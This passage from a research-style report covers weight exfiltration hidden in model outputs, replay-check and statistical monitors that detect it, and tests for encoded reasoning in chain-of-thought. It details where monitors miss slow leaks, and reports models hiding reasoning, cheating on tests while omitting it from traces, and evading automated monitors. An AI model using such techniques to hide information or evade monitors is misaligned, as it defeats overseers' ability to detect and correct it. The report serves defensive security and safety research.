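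An organisation that cannot run these tests can still limit what an attacker would gain. The attack works only if the prompt contains a secret the model has learned to leak and the attacker sees the answer. The organisation could keep the downloaded model for internal work and use a different model, with no access to confidential files, to write public text. If public text has to draw on those files, a person or a paraphraser from another source could reword all of it before release.

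## Model weights hidden in responses: checking a server by replaying its work

In the TrojanStego scenario, an organisation runs a tampered model on computers it trusts. A company that serves its own model to customers can face the opposite problem, where the model is sound but an intruder has taken over the server. The intruder could then hide the server's most valuable secret, the model's weights, in ordinary answers. Rinberg and colleagues studied this attack and designed a defence in which a trusted machine repeats the server's work and looks for tokens that an uncompromised server would not have produced.

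The intruder might instead copy a backup or misuse a developer's login. The company can restrict those routes without affecting its customers, but it cannot stop the server from sending answers. An accomplice with a customer account only has to ask questions, collect the answers and reassemble the weights from the bits hidden in them. Since the intruder controls the sampling, the hiding can be perfectly secure.

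### Limiting how much data can leave

The simplest defence is a cap on outgoing data. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) proposes this because weights are very large files. If only 10 gigabytes a day can leave a data centre, nobody can steal more than that, whatever method they use. The cap works even if an intruder completely controls the inference servers, as long as something outside those servers enforces it.

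Anthropic says it uses this defence. Its *Activating ASL3 protections*, published in May 2025, announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" (egress is traffic that leaves the secure environment). A longer Anthropic report lists these controls among the company's measures to protect weights from non-state attackers.

A provider can't set the cap below what its customers need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day, roughly the size of a large model. A cap just above that would delay the theft of a one-terabyte model by only about a day. The thief could also work slowly and stay well under the cap. A comment on Greenblatt's post gives the example of a leak of 128 bytes per user session. With a billion sessions a month, that would leak a 0.64-terabyte model in about five months.

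Compression can help both providers and attackers. Text usually compresses much better than weights do, so a provider could compress its answers before sending them and lower the cap. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests that the most capable models send out only short answers to questions from a weaker model, which then writes the full text. But Brown and Mazeika, in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, estimate that an attacker could shrink the weights up to 16-fold with little loss. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) points out that the attacker can accept slow decompression and repair some of the damage by fine-tuning.

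### Fixing the random draw in advance

A replay check reduces how much hidden data each answer can carry. Before the server generates an answer, the provider fixes the random seed. A logging system outside the server records the question, the answer, the seed and the model version. A separate verification server then picks answers from the log at random, works out which tokens the model should have produced with that seed, and compares them with the tokens the customer received.

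Rinberg and colleagues concentrated on a sampling method called Gumbel-max, which the popular serving software vLLM uses. The software generates a random number for each token from the seed, adds it to the token's raw score, or logit, and outputs the token with the highest total:

token = the i that maximises ℓ_i + T · g_i, where g_i = −ln(−ln u_i)

Here ℓ_i is the logit, T is the temperature, and u_i is a number between 0 and 1 generated from the seed. Suppose a sentence has reached "They live in a very", the temperature is 1, and the model is choosing among three words:

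| Token | Logit | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| big | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| large | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| old | 1.1 | −0.4 | 0.7 |

With this seed, the procedure selects "large". Other seeds give different noise, and over many seeds it selects "big" 50% of the time, "large" 30% and "old" 20%, matching the model's probabilities, so customers still get varied answers. But anyone who knows the seed and the logits can work out which word should appear here, so a server that writes "old" has departed from the procedure, even if the sentence sounds natural.

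The verification server feeds the question and the customer's answer through the model in a single pass. This gives the logits at every position, based on the original words before it, and the server then applies the seed's noise to each position separately. If the server generated a new answer instead, a small difference, such as "sat on" where the original had "sat beside", could change everything after it, even if the original hid nothing.

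Checks that ignore the seed leave a dishonest provider much more freedom. For example, some methods compare a fingerprint of the model's internal activations. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiFR* that the provider could write any text it liked, run it through the model and submit a matching fingerprint. The match would prove only that the model had processed the text, not that it had generated it.

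### Why honest servers disagree

A mismatch alone doesn't prove tampering, because computers round numbers, and the result can depend on the order in which they add them. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits and rounds after each addition gets 100 when it adds 0.4 to 100, and still gets 100 when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

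Graphics processors use far more digits, but they have the same problem. The order in which they add numbers can depend on the type of processor, the software, and how many other requests the server is handling. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, a tiny difference can also change which parts process a token.

These errors rarely change the winning token. In the example, "large" leads by 0.4, far more than ordinary rounding would move a total. If the noise for "big" had been 1.199 instead of 0.3, "big" would have won just as clearly, by 3.199 to 2.7. With noise of 0.699, the totals would be 2.699 for "big" and 2.700 for "large", so close that either word could win on an honest server.

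Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly on replay. When a token differed, there were usually only two or three candidates. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured mismatch rates of 0.40% to 1.75% on four models. Roughly 10% to 40% of tokens differed where the top candidates were closest, compared with fewer than 0.1% where the top candidate had the widest lead. Because an answer contains many tokens, between 41% and 87% of honest answers had at least one mismatch, and a provider that required a perfect match would reject them all.

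### Turning mismatches into a limit on leaked bits

The verifier therefore asks how plausible each mismatch is. Rinberg and colleagues define a token's fixed-seed sampling likelihood as the probability that an honest server, using the recorded seed, would have produced it despite rounding differences. Their estimate for Gumbel-max sampling is called Token-DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues developed alongside it for checking model providers. For a contest between two tokens it comes to

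likelihood = Φ(−Δ / (w√2))

where Δ is the served token's shortfall from the winning total, w is the assumed size of the rounding noise in each logit, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If w is 0.01, a token that falls short by 0.001 has a likelihood of 47%. A server that writes "big" in the original example falls short by 0.4, and the likelihood is practically zero.

The verifier accepts any token whose likelihood is above a threshold τ. If A_t is the set of acceptable tokens at position t, a thief who wants to avoid detection can hide at most

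Σ_t log₂ |A_t|

bits in the answer. One acceptable token allows no hidden bits, and a tie between two allows one. If 2% of the positions in a 500-token answer have two acceptable tokens, the whole answer can carry at most ten bits. The limit applies to any code the thief might invent, whereas the detector in StegoGuard-LM had to learn what hidden messages looked like.

The likelihood estimate also makes errors. It gave the worst possible score to about 0.1% of the tokens sampled correctly from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. To reduce such errors, Rinberg and colleagues added a check on the token's rank among the model's logits before noise is added. A token that fails the likelihood test but is among the model's top eight choices counts as suspicious, and one that fails both tests counts as dangerous. When calculating the leak, they allow three bits (log₂ 8) for a suspicious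 token and the maximum of about 17 bits for a dangerous one.

### What the tests found

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, using up to 500 tokens per answer. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check limited the leak to under 0.5% of the maximum while wrongly marking about 0.01% of honest tokens as dangerous. That error rate is approximate because it represents only about 25 tokens out of at most 250,000. Results were slightly worse with prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens.

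A server free to choose any token in the vocabulary could send about 17 bits per token, which is the maximum in this comparison. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) converts the result to roughly 0.1 bits per token, about 200 times less than the maximum.

That factor overstates the benefit against a careful thief. A server that used all 17 bits would produce gibberish, which even a simple filter would catch. Roger and Greenblatt's measurement implies that Llama 2's answers can hide only about 2.4 bits per token, assuming a token averages four characters. Against a thief who already has to write natural text, the replay check would reduce the leak by a factor of about 25.

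The slowdown also depends on the prompts, which the thief's accomplice can choose. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, tested six models and found that the slowdown fell to between 60-fold and 118-fold when the attacker controlled the prompts. Rinberg and colleagues assume an accomplice who can do this, but they measured their 200-fold slowdown on ordinary conversations, so it does not cover the worst case they set out to defend against.

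### How long a theft would take

Rinberg and colleagues consider a one-terabyte model on a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day. The first two rows of the table are their estimates. The third row applies Kezins's slowdown to the same service, and the last two also assume the 16-fold compression that Brown and Mazeika describe.

| Conditions | Minimum time to steal the model |
|---|---|
| No replay check | about 1 day |
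| Replay check, ordinary prompts | over 200 days |
| Replay check, attacker controls the prompts | 60 to 118 days |
| Replay check, ordinary prompts, compressed weights | over 12 days |
| Replay check, attacker controls the prompts, compressed weights | about 4 to 7 days |

A real thief would probably need longer, because these figures apply only if the thief uses every bit the check allows. That would require the accomplice to have a near-perfect copy of the model's probabilities. Rinberg and colleagues consider this possible if the thief has already stolen a smaller model and is using the servers that run it to leak a larger one.

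The time also depends on how much text the service sends. Cankaya and colleagues consider an attacker who controls all 200,000 graphics processors in a cluster generating answers at full capacity. Such a cluster would produce more than a hundred times as much text as the service in the table. At 0.1 bits per token, the attacker could leak a terabyte in under three days despite the replay check. The check limits the share of traffic that can carry stolen data, so a provider would still want to cap total traffic.

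Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three speeds of theft:

- A fast theft is over before anyone can react, for example because 10,000 compromised servers each send out a different ten-thousandth of the weights.
- An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, which gives a security team time to notice and intervene.
- A slow theft takes months or years, by which time newer models may have made the stolen one much less valuable.

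According to *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a data cap slows a theft from fast to intermediate speed, and monitoring combined with a response can make it slow. A replay check might leave a well-prepared thief at the intermediate speed, by the estimates in the table. The security team could use the extra time to isolate servers, examine recent code changes, or slow down accounts and machines that produce many suspicious tokens. If an attacker physically seized a data centre, a cap could also give the owner time to recover the hardware.

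Rinberg and colleagues describe the attackers they have in mind using five security levels from the research organisation RAND. Level 1 can probably stop amateurs, level 2 opportunistic professionals, and level 3 cybercrime groups and insiders. Level 4 can probably stop most standard operations by the leading cyber powers, and level 5 could plausibly stop most of their top-priority ones. The replay check is meant to help a provider move from level 3 to level 4 and to lay some of the groundwork for level 5. It can't achieve either level by itself, because a thief could still steal the weights another way.

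### What the provider has to trust

The check assumes that the intruder controls the inference server but not the systems around it. The log must contain every outgoing message exactly as the customer received it. Otherwise the server could send the weights in an unlogged message, or log an honest answer after sending a different one. Rinberg and colleagues recommend a tamper-evident log and a rule that no answer leaves without a matching question. The intruder also must not be able to predict which answers the verifier will check.

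The verification server must also be free of the intruder. It is easier to secure than the inference server because it can run slowly, on simple code, with almost no connection to the outside. A different team could manage it, or it could run a copy of the software from before the break-in. It also holds the weights, so the provider should let it send out little more than its verdicts.

To rule out the seed channel that Mächtle and colleagues found, the seed has to come from outside the inference server. Even an outside seed is unsafe if the server can keep requesting new ones until it gets a useful one. Rinberg and colleagues let outside users choose seeds in their main threat model but not in their detailed assumptions. Forbidding users to choose seeds is safer, because an accomplice could search for combinations of seed and prompt that produce many near-ties.

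Keeping the seed secret from the accomplice should reduce the leak further. Rinberg and colleagues prove that the leak is at most slightly more than 0.02 bits per token in a simplified case where 2% of positions, scattered at random, allow two tokens. The proof assumes the server cannot search through many possible answers for a convenient one, and they warn that well-chosen prompts could break its assumptions.

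They also assume that the thief cannot send information through the timing of messages. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway to block that route. It would release data on a fixed schedule and overwrite unused fields in the data's packaging, but they have not yet tested it on real hardware.

Even if all these assumptions hold, Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the check offers no protection when revealing the weights is part of the model's intended behaviour. The verifier runs the same model, so it reproduces the same output. For the same reason, a TrojanStego model would pass, and so would an assistant that follows a malicious instruction in an email.

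Replay checks also protect small secrets poorly. At 0.1 bits per token, a 500-token answer can carry 50 bits, so three answers are enough for a 128-bit encryption key. A thief who had already copied an encrypted backup of the weights would need only that key to decrypt it.

### What it costs to replay the work

Checking an answer by replaying it takes less computing than writing it, because a model writes one token at a time but can process a finished text all at once. Karvonen and colleagues say this is typically three to five times faster, so replaying every answer would take roughly a fifth to a third of the computing needed to write them. Cryptographic proofs could verify a server's work without a replay, but one recent system takes about 44 minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model.

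Most providers would check only a sample. If 1% of answers carry stolen data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100. The answers will already have reached the accomplice by the time the provider checks them, so sampling can reveal a theft but not block it. A provider could instead hold back each answer until it passes and regenerate those that fail, but it would have to check every answer and make customers wait.

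The provider may also have to change how it serves the model. The verifier must copy the sampling procedure exactly, and neither team tested speculative decoding, a common technique in which a smaller model drafts tokens to speed up the main one. Differences in software can also hide tampering. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on a second software package, the discrepancies in honest runs were as large as those caused by one of the faults they wanted to detect. The check works best when both machines use the same hardware and software.

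A more thorough solution is to make the server's arithmetic fully repeatable, so that an honest server produces no mismatches for the thief to imitate. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software that does this for one of its large models, apparently with little loss of speed. The provider would still need the log and the verifier. Rinberg and colleagues suggest an easier partial measure, in which the server settles near-ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order.

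Replay checks can also find ordinary faults, so a provider has a reason to run them even if it thinks theft is unlikely. Karvonen and colleagues could tell within 300 tokens when a provider was running a model at reduced 4-bit precision. They also mention a bug at Anthropic that stopped the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. Customers can run the same check on a provider of open-weight models, but not on closed models, because they don't have the weights. There is little public evidence that replay checks are being used against theft. Rinberg and colleagues thank Jacob Lagerros for insights from implementing their scheme in real-world settings, but don't say where.

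A provider also needs to decide what to do when the check flags a token. At an error rate of one token in 10,000, about one in 20 honest answers of 500 tokens would contain a token marked as dangerous. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues simulated an alarm that went off at the first such token. For every model, it went off within 250 honest answers in at least 98% of simulations. Rinberg and colleagues leave each provider to decide how to combine scores from many tokens and answers before raising an alarm.

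## Very slow leaks: gathering evidence over many responses

A patient thief can change so few tokens that no single response looks more suspicious than a response with no hidden data. The provider then has to combine evidence from many responses to detect the leak.

Researchers first encountered this problem in images. Ker's *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* describes a criminal who splits a secret into small pieces and hides them among the innocent photographs on a computer. A single photograph almost never contains enough evidence to detect hidden data with a false-positive rate as low as one in 100,000. If the police test each photograph separately, they will get many positive results even when the owner has hidden nothing.

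A test that wrongly flags 1% of honest responses has a 92% chance of flagging an honest server at least once in 250 responses. Keeping a running total does not solve the problem if the provider applies an ordinary significance test after each response, because chance will eventually push the total past the test's threshold. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace warnings about this practice back to the 1940s, when the mathematician William Feller noticed that researchers studying extra-sensory perception kept adding data until their results looked significant. A provider that applies such a test to its servers all year is doing much the same.

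### Why a slower leak is harder to catch

In the earlier synonym example, clean text uses "large" in 25% of the places where either word would fit, and a simple code raises this to 50%. If the sender uses only one place in ten and leaves the rest to the model, "large" appears 27.5% of the time, an excess of 2.5 percentage points.

After n choices, the expected excess is nδ, where δ is the deviation from the normal rate p. The count also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). For the excess to reach three standard deviations, which chance alone would produce about once in 740 attempts, the warden needs

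n = 9p(1 − p) / δ²

| Places the sender uses | Excess of "large" | Choices the warden needs | Bits sent by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25 points | 27 | 27 |
| One in 10 | 2.5 points | 2,700 | 270 |
| One in 100 | 0.25 points | 270,000 | 2,700 |

Evidence grows with the square of the sender's deviation from normal output, so a sender who leaks at a tenth of the rate forces the warden to collect a hundred times as much text for the same evidence. By then, the sender has leaked ten times as much.

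### The square-root law

The same arithmetic limits a sender who has a fixed amount of text. To stay hidden over n choices, the sender has to keep the deviation below roughly 1/√n. The total payload can therefore grow only in proportion to √n, so four times as much text lets the sender hide only twice as much data.

This is the square-root law of steganographic capacity. In *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (2010), Ker dates the conjecture to 2005 and the first proof to 2006. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) tested four detection methods over a range of payload and cover sizes and found close agreement with the law.

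The law applies only to imperfect senders, whose messages disturb the statistics of the cover. A perfect sender leaves no deviation to add up and can hide an amount proportional to the length of the text. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) proves the law for covers in which each element depends only on the one before, provided the sender's changes are independent of one another. It argues that perfect systems are unlikely for digital media, because neither side knows the exact statistics of innocent covers. Ker showed that the sender and receiver also need a secret key that grows at least in proportion to the payload, or a warden can detect the message.

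Other researchers question how widely the law holds. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) attributes the conflicting results to disagreement over what counts as a realistic scheme. According to *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016), the law need not hold when the sender can write the cover instead of only altering it.

An intruder on an inference server writes the cover text, so a warden who sees only the text cannot rely on the law. Under a replay check, however, the intruder must cause mismatches to send anything. Evidence from these mismatches accumulates over many responses, unless they look just like an honest server's rounding errors.

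The provider also has to decide which responses to group together when adding up evidence. Ker found that if the warden counts the photographs that give a positive reading, the sender should fill a few of them to capacity, but if the warden averages the readings, spreading the message out makes no difference. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a weight thief could use every token sent to one customer, the first token sent to many customers, or everything one processor produces. No single way of grouping the evidence is best for all three.

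### A running score with a limit on false alarms

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built a monitor that a provider can check after every response without false alarms accumulating. It uses an e-process, a running score that starts at one and is multiplied by a new factor after each response. If the server is honest, the score rarely grows large.

Ramdas and colleagues explain such scores as bets. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets repeatedly that the server is dishonest, at odds that would be fair or unfavourable if it were honest. Against an honest server, the gambler cannot make money on average. The chance of ever reaching 200 units, however long the gambler plays, is therefore at most 1 in 200, since a higher chance would let the gambler profit on average by stopping there. This result is called Ville's inequality.

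The monitor bets on whether a response contains a suspicious kind of mismatch. Most honest mismatches happen when two tokens are nearly tied, so a mismatch is more suspicious if the prescribed token was well ahead. The provider sets a minimum lead and records A = 1 if the response contains a mismatch with at least that lead, and A = 0 otherwise. After each response,

new score = old score × [1 + λ(A − q)]

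Here q is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest responses trigger the event, and λ is the size of the bet. The monitor sets λ using only earlier responses. It sets λ to zero if their estimated event rate is no higher than q, and increases λ as the rate rises above q. Capping λ at 0.5/q means that one response without the event can at most halve the score.

For example, suppose q is 20% and six of the first seven responses trigger the event:

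| Response | Event? | Bet λ | Factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1.875 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | yes | 2.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | no | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.75 |
| 4 | yes | 2.5 | 3 | 11.25 |
| 5 | yes | 2.5 | 3 | 33.75 |
| 6 | yes | 2.5 | 3 | 101.25 |
| 7 | yes | 2.5 | 3 | 303.75 |

At a bet of 2.5, an honest server with an event rate of 20% would triple the score a fifth of the time and halve it otherwise. The average factor is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average.

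The full monitor keeps seven scores, each with a different minimum lead, and raises an alarm when their average reaches 200. One score can trigger the alarm alone if it reaches 1,400, which would take two more events in the example. Because the monitor averages the scores, the provider doesn't have to guess whether a thief will cause many mismatches at near-ties or a few at wide leads.

The threshold of 200 limits the chance of a false alarm to 0.5% if the estimates of q are high enough. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the chance that the estimates are too low. The total chance of a false alarm is then at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. This limit is for a single monitor, so a provider that ran 1,000 of them, one per server, could expect up to about ten false alarms.

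### What the monitor caught and missed

The experiment covered two conventional models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-32B, and two mixture-of-experts models, OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each model, the researchers used 125 honest responses to set the minimum leads and another 125 to set the values of q. They tested on 250 further prompts from the same collection of chatbot conversations. To see how much the order of responses mattered, they drew 1,000 streams of 250 responses from each test set, with repeats allowed.

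One type of sender could see the model's scores for each token but not the seed. It hid its message by choosing among tokens with almost equal scores, without knowing which one the seed would prescribe. The monitor caught this sender in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model, and never raised an alarm on honest streams. A rule that raised an alarm at the first "dangerous" token missed the sender every time, because the chosen tokens were all near the top of the model's ranking and the rule classed them as only suspicious.

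These senders hid an estimated 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token. If their responses were about as long as the honest ones, they would still have leaked roughly 130 to 740 bits before the median alarm, enough for at least one 128-bit encryption key.

The other type of sender had the seed, so it could compute the prescribed token and the runner-up. It hid a bit only where the two were close, and wrote the prescribed token everywhere else. The researchers tried three limits on how close the two had to be. The table shows the hidden bits per token and the share of streams in which the monitor caught the sender.

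| Model | Strictest limit | Middle limit | Loosest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 bits, 0% | 0.018 bits, 46% | 0.036 bits, 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 bits, 6% | 0.026 bits, 100% | 0.047 bits, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.010 bits, 0% | 0.024 bits, 0% | 0.046 bits, 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.007 bits, 0% | 0.017 bits, 0% | 0.030 bits, 0% |

For Qwen3-32B, the median number of responses needed to raise an alarm rose from 30 to 85 when the leak rate fell from 0.047 to 0.026 bits per token. The inverse-square rule predicts about 100. The slower sender leaked more before the alarm, roughly 980 bits compared with 640.

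A leak of 0.026 bits per token was always caught on Qwen3-32B, while a faster leak of 0.030 was never caught on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The difference comes from the honest traffic, in which 41% to 87% of responses contain a mismatch. The minimum leads help only if honest mismatches are rare at wide leads. Such mismatches were more common on the two mixture-of-experts models, which made leaks harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that results from four models cannot show that the architecture is responsible, because the models also differ in other ways.

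A provider can hinder the sender by keeping the seed from the part of the system that an intruder might control, for instance by picking tokens on an isolated machine. Withholding the probabilities of alternative tokens from customers would also defeat the decoders in this experiment, which need those probabilities to reconstruct the code. Anthropic's main interface does not offer them, and Google is phasing them out for its Gemini 3 models. The sender could still use a slower code that the accomplice can read from the text alone.

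### Where the guarantee stops

The 1% bound applies only to false alarms, so the monitor can still miss a leak. If a sender triggers each event at a rate no higher than q, the score does not tend to grow, and waiting longer will not help. Small calibration sets put q further above the honest rate. If none of 125 honest responses triggers an event, the method still sets q at about 5.6%, so a sender could trigger that event in one response out of 20 without building up evidence. For an event that honest responses trigger 75% of the time, q would be about 86% with 125 calibration responses and about 76% with 12,500. A provider that records many more honest responses could therefore detect slower leaks.

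The guarantee also assumes that live traffic has the same mix of prompts, model, hardware and software as the calibration run, and that no one was leaking data while the provider collected the calibration responses. Otherwise, the leak would become part of the baseline. A new type of customer or a software update could raise the honest mismatch rate and cause false alarms. The experiment ran one request at a time, but busy servers process many together, which Rinberg and colleagues identify as the most common source of numerical noise. Leaks might therefore be harder to detect in a live service.

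A break-in after a long honest period takes longer to detect, because the monitor sets its bets using the average event rate over the server's whole history. Suppose honest responses trigger an event 5% of the time, q is 10%, and a leak raises the rate to 60%. A new monitor would usually catch the leak within about ten responses. If the leak began after 10,000 honest responses, the average would take another 1,000 responses to pass 10%, and the monitor would not begin to bet on that event until then. The provider could restart the score every day, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, and with the threshold at 200, there could be up to about two false alarms a year.

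The provider would also have to replay every response to match the speed in the experiment. If it replayed only one in 100, an alarm after 14 replayed responses would come after about 1,400 served ones. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the sender without the seed would have leaked about 47,000 bits by then, instead of 470.

### What a missed leak is worth

The fastest leak that the monitor missed on Qwen3-30B-A3B carried 0.030 bits per token. Honest responses from this model averaged about 280 tokens, so each response could hide about 8.5 bits, and a stream of 250 could hide about 2,100. That is enough for eight 256-bit encryption keys. The number of responses needed at this rate depends on the size of the secret:

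| Secret | Size | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|
| Six-digit login code | 20 bits | 3 |
| 128-bit encryption key | 128 bits | 16 |
| 256-bit encryption key | 256 bits | 31 |
| Uncompressed memo of 3,000 characters | 24,000 bits | about 2,800 |
| One-gigabyte customer database | 8 billion bits | about 940 million |
| One terabyte of model weights | 8 trillion bits | about 940 billion |

A few hundred responses are too few to steal weights, but a large service sends far more. The service in the earlier example sends out 1,000 gigabytes of text a day. If an intruder controlled every server and used every response, a leak of 0.030 bits per token would take almost three years to carry a terabyte. Compressing the weights 16-fold would cut that to a little over two months. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* finds that the time also depends heavily on how many accounts the thief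 can use and what kind of output the model produces, and suggests that defences could target these too.

### Secrets that a rate limit cannot protect

Limiting the rate of a leak works for secrets that are very large and lose their value with time, such as model weights. A large database may also be too big to steal whole, but a thief could take only the most valuable records.

Cryptographers have tried to give keys the same advantage by making them enormous. Bellare, Kane and Rogaway (*Big-Key Symmetric Encryption*, 2016) propose this as a defence against malware that tries to send a user's key out of a computer. Each use of the key draws on only a small part of it, so the larger size mainly takes up storage and has little effect on speed. The scheme limits a thief's ability to guess the part needed next, even after some information about the key has leaked. On a server that sends a million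 responses a day, the missed leak would carry about one megabyte, or 0.1% of a one-gigabyte key. But an intruder on a server that holds the key could decrypt a short message there and leak its contents instead.

Replacing a key regularly helps only if the provider does so before the thief has received enough of it. At 8.5 bits per response, a thief could receive a 256-bit key in 31 responses. A busy server might send those in under a minute, so even a key that expires after an hour could be stolen while it is still useful. The provider should schedule replacements by the number of responses sent, not by the time elapsed. Even after a stolen key is replaced, it will still decrypt any old files encrypted with it.

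Some schemes stay secure even if part of the secret key leaks between replacements of the key. Those in *Cryptography Against Continuous Memory Attacks* tolerate a leak of up to about half the key in each period, or about a third under a weaker mathematical assumption. With a 4,096-bit key and a limit of one half, the missed leak would reach the limit after about 240 responses, so the provider would have to replace the secret key before then.

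Most small secrets are safer kept off the inference server. For example, the server does not need the key to an encrypted backup of the weights, and a separate machine can sign in to other services on its behalf without revealing the password. A provider can't keep confidential prompts off the server, because the model has to read them, and nobody can change a patient's diagnosis after it leaks, as they could a password. A customer with such data could pay for a server that handles nobody else's requests, so that a thief with an ordinary account would never receive a response from the machine that holds it.

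## Hidden content in reasoning traces: tests a developer can run before release

In most of the cases so far, an attacker arranged the hidden message by breaking into a server, tampering with a model's training or planting instructions in an email. A model could also hide information from its developer, for its own use, in the reasoning trace it writes before it answers.

### Why developers read the traces

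A model that works through a hard problem in writing often includes its plan in the reasoning trace. If it is going to make a program pass a test by copying in the expected output instead of fixing the bug, it may write this in the trace before it edits the code. Developers therefore have a second model, called a monitor, read traces for signs of misconduct. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) calls this a foundational safety technique for agents.

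Reasoning traces matter most when a model's actions look harmless, because the reasoning is then the main clue. In *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, Brodsky (2026) describes new research suggesting that monitoring can fail in these cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 also notes that the model had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors.

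A reasoning trace can mislead a monitor even if nothing in it is encoded. The model may omit the fact that decided its answer, or work out the decisive step in its activations and never write it down. In encoded reasoning, the decisive step is in the text, but in a form the monitor cannot read. The tests described here cover only encoded reasoning, so a model that passes them may still produce incomplete traces.

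Developers can cause encoded reasoning by accident. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues (2025) penalised models for using particular words in their traces. The models switched to other words and kept solving the task the same way. When earlier researchers banned models from mentioning a particular form of cheating, the models stopped mentioning it but kept cheating. Penalising a model for what its trace reveals may therefore remove the evidence of a behaviour without stopping it.

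### Why odd wording proves little

Nobody has a cover distribution for reasoning traces. Traces from another model are a poor substitute, because normal reasoning varies a lot between models and training methods.

Many researchers have instead asked another model whether a trace looks illegible or suspicious. Anwar and colleagues point out that this test can flag harmless traces and miss coded ones. Training can leave odd habits in a trace that serve no purpose. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a passage in which OpenAI's o3 used words very strangely, and say it is unclear whether the model was encoding something. A coded trace can also look normal. Tailor and colleagues found that monitors usually rated responses with coded synonyms as less suspicious than clean ones.

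Two newer tests do not depend on how a trace looks. Both measure how useful the trace is, and to whom.

### Training on paraphrased traces

Fabien Roger, who had co-written the 2023 paraphrasing experiment, described one of these tests on Anthropic's alignment blog in 2025. It looks for codes that a model picked up during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The base model, which is the version from before that stage, should not know such a code. The test has four steps:

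1. Collect traces in which the finished model reached the correct answer.
2. Have another model paraphrase them, to destroy any code while keeping the reasoning.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the base model on the original traces and another copy on the paraphrases.
4. Give both copies new problems and compare their scores.

This method is known as paraphrase-and-distil because training one model on the output of another is called distillation. If the copy trained on original traces solves 70% of the new problems and the copy trained on paraphrases solves 69%, the paraphraser removed little that was useful for solving them. If the second copy solves only 50%, the paraphraser removed something useful, possibly a code.

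Roger tested Claude 3.7 and found no encoded reasoning. Karpov considers this weak evidence that models at the time did not encode their reasoning.

Anthropic later used the method on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The test appears in the system card's evaluations of sabotage and deception, under the heading "Ruling out encoded content in extended thinking". Extended thinking is Anthropic's name for the mode in which Claude reasons at length before answering. Anthropic concluded that none of the issues it identified in its safety evaluations reached a concerning level. The heading and that conclusion suggest that the test found no large difference between the two copies.

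According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that had publicly reported a test for encoded reasoning as of April 2026. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the test because they would need the base model as well as the traces.

### How the test can pass a model wrongly

The test depends on the paraphraser disrupting any hidden code. If a code survives the rewriting, both copies of the base model can learn it and will score equally well, so the developer sees the same result as if there were no code.

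In Anwar and colleagues' loan experiment, most of the codes for nationality survived mild paraphrasing, and those based on content survived even aggressive paraphrasing. They adapted the mild paraphraser's instructions from those Roger wrote for maths traces. The mild paraphraser kept roughly half to three quarters of the original pairs of neighbouring words, while the aggressive one replaced 68% to 84% of them.

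A developer can also get a reassuring result because the base model failed to learn the code from a limited number of traces. A worrying result can be wrong if the paraphraser dropped genuine reasoning steps, as the aggressive one did with financial details, or if the paraphrases are harder to learn from. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the method is a poor test for encoded reasoning because each possible result has both an innocent and a worrying explanation.

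That verdict seems a little harsh. They trained their models on explicit examples of each code, and acknowledge that a code that emerges during reinforcement learning may be messier and easier to destroy. They also note that a maths trace probably offers fewer ways to hide something in the content than a loan summary does, although Zhou and May did hide messages in the steps of maths solutions. A pass is reasonable evidence against a code in the wording, provided the paraphraser changed the wording thoroughly, but weak evidence against a code in the content. A developer could check the paraphraser beforehand by planting known codes in some traces and seeing which it removes.

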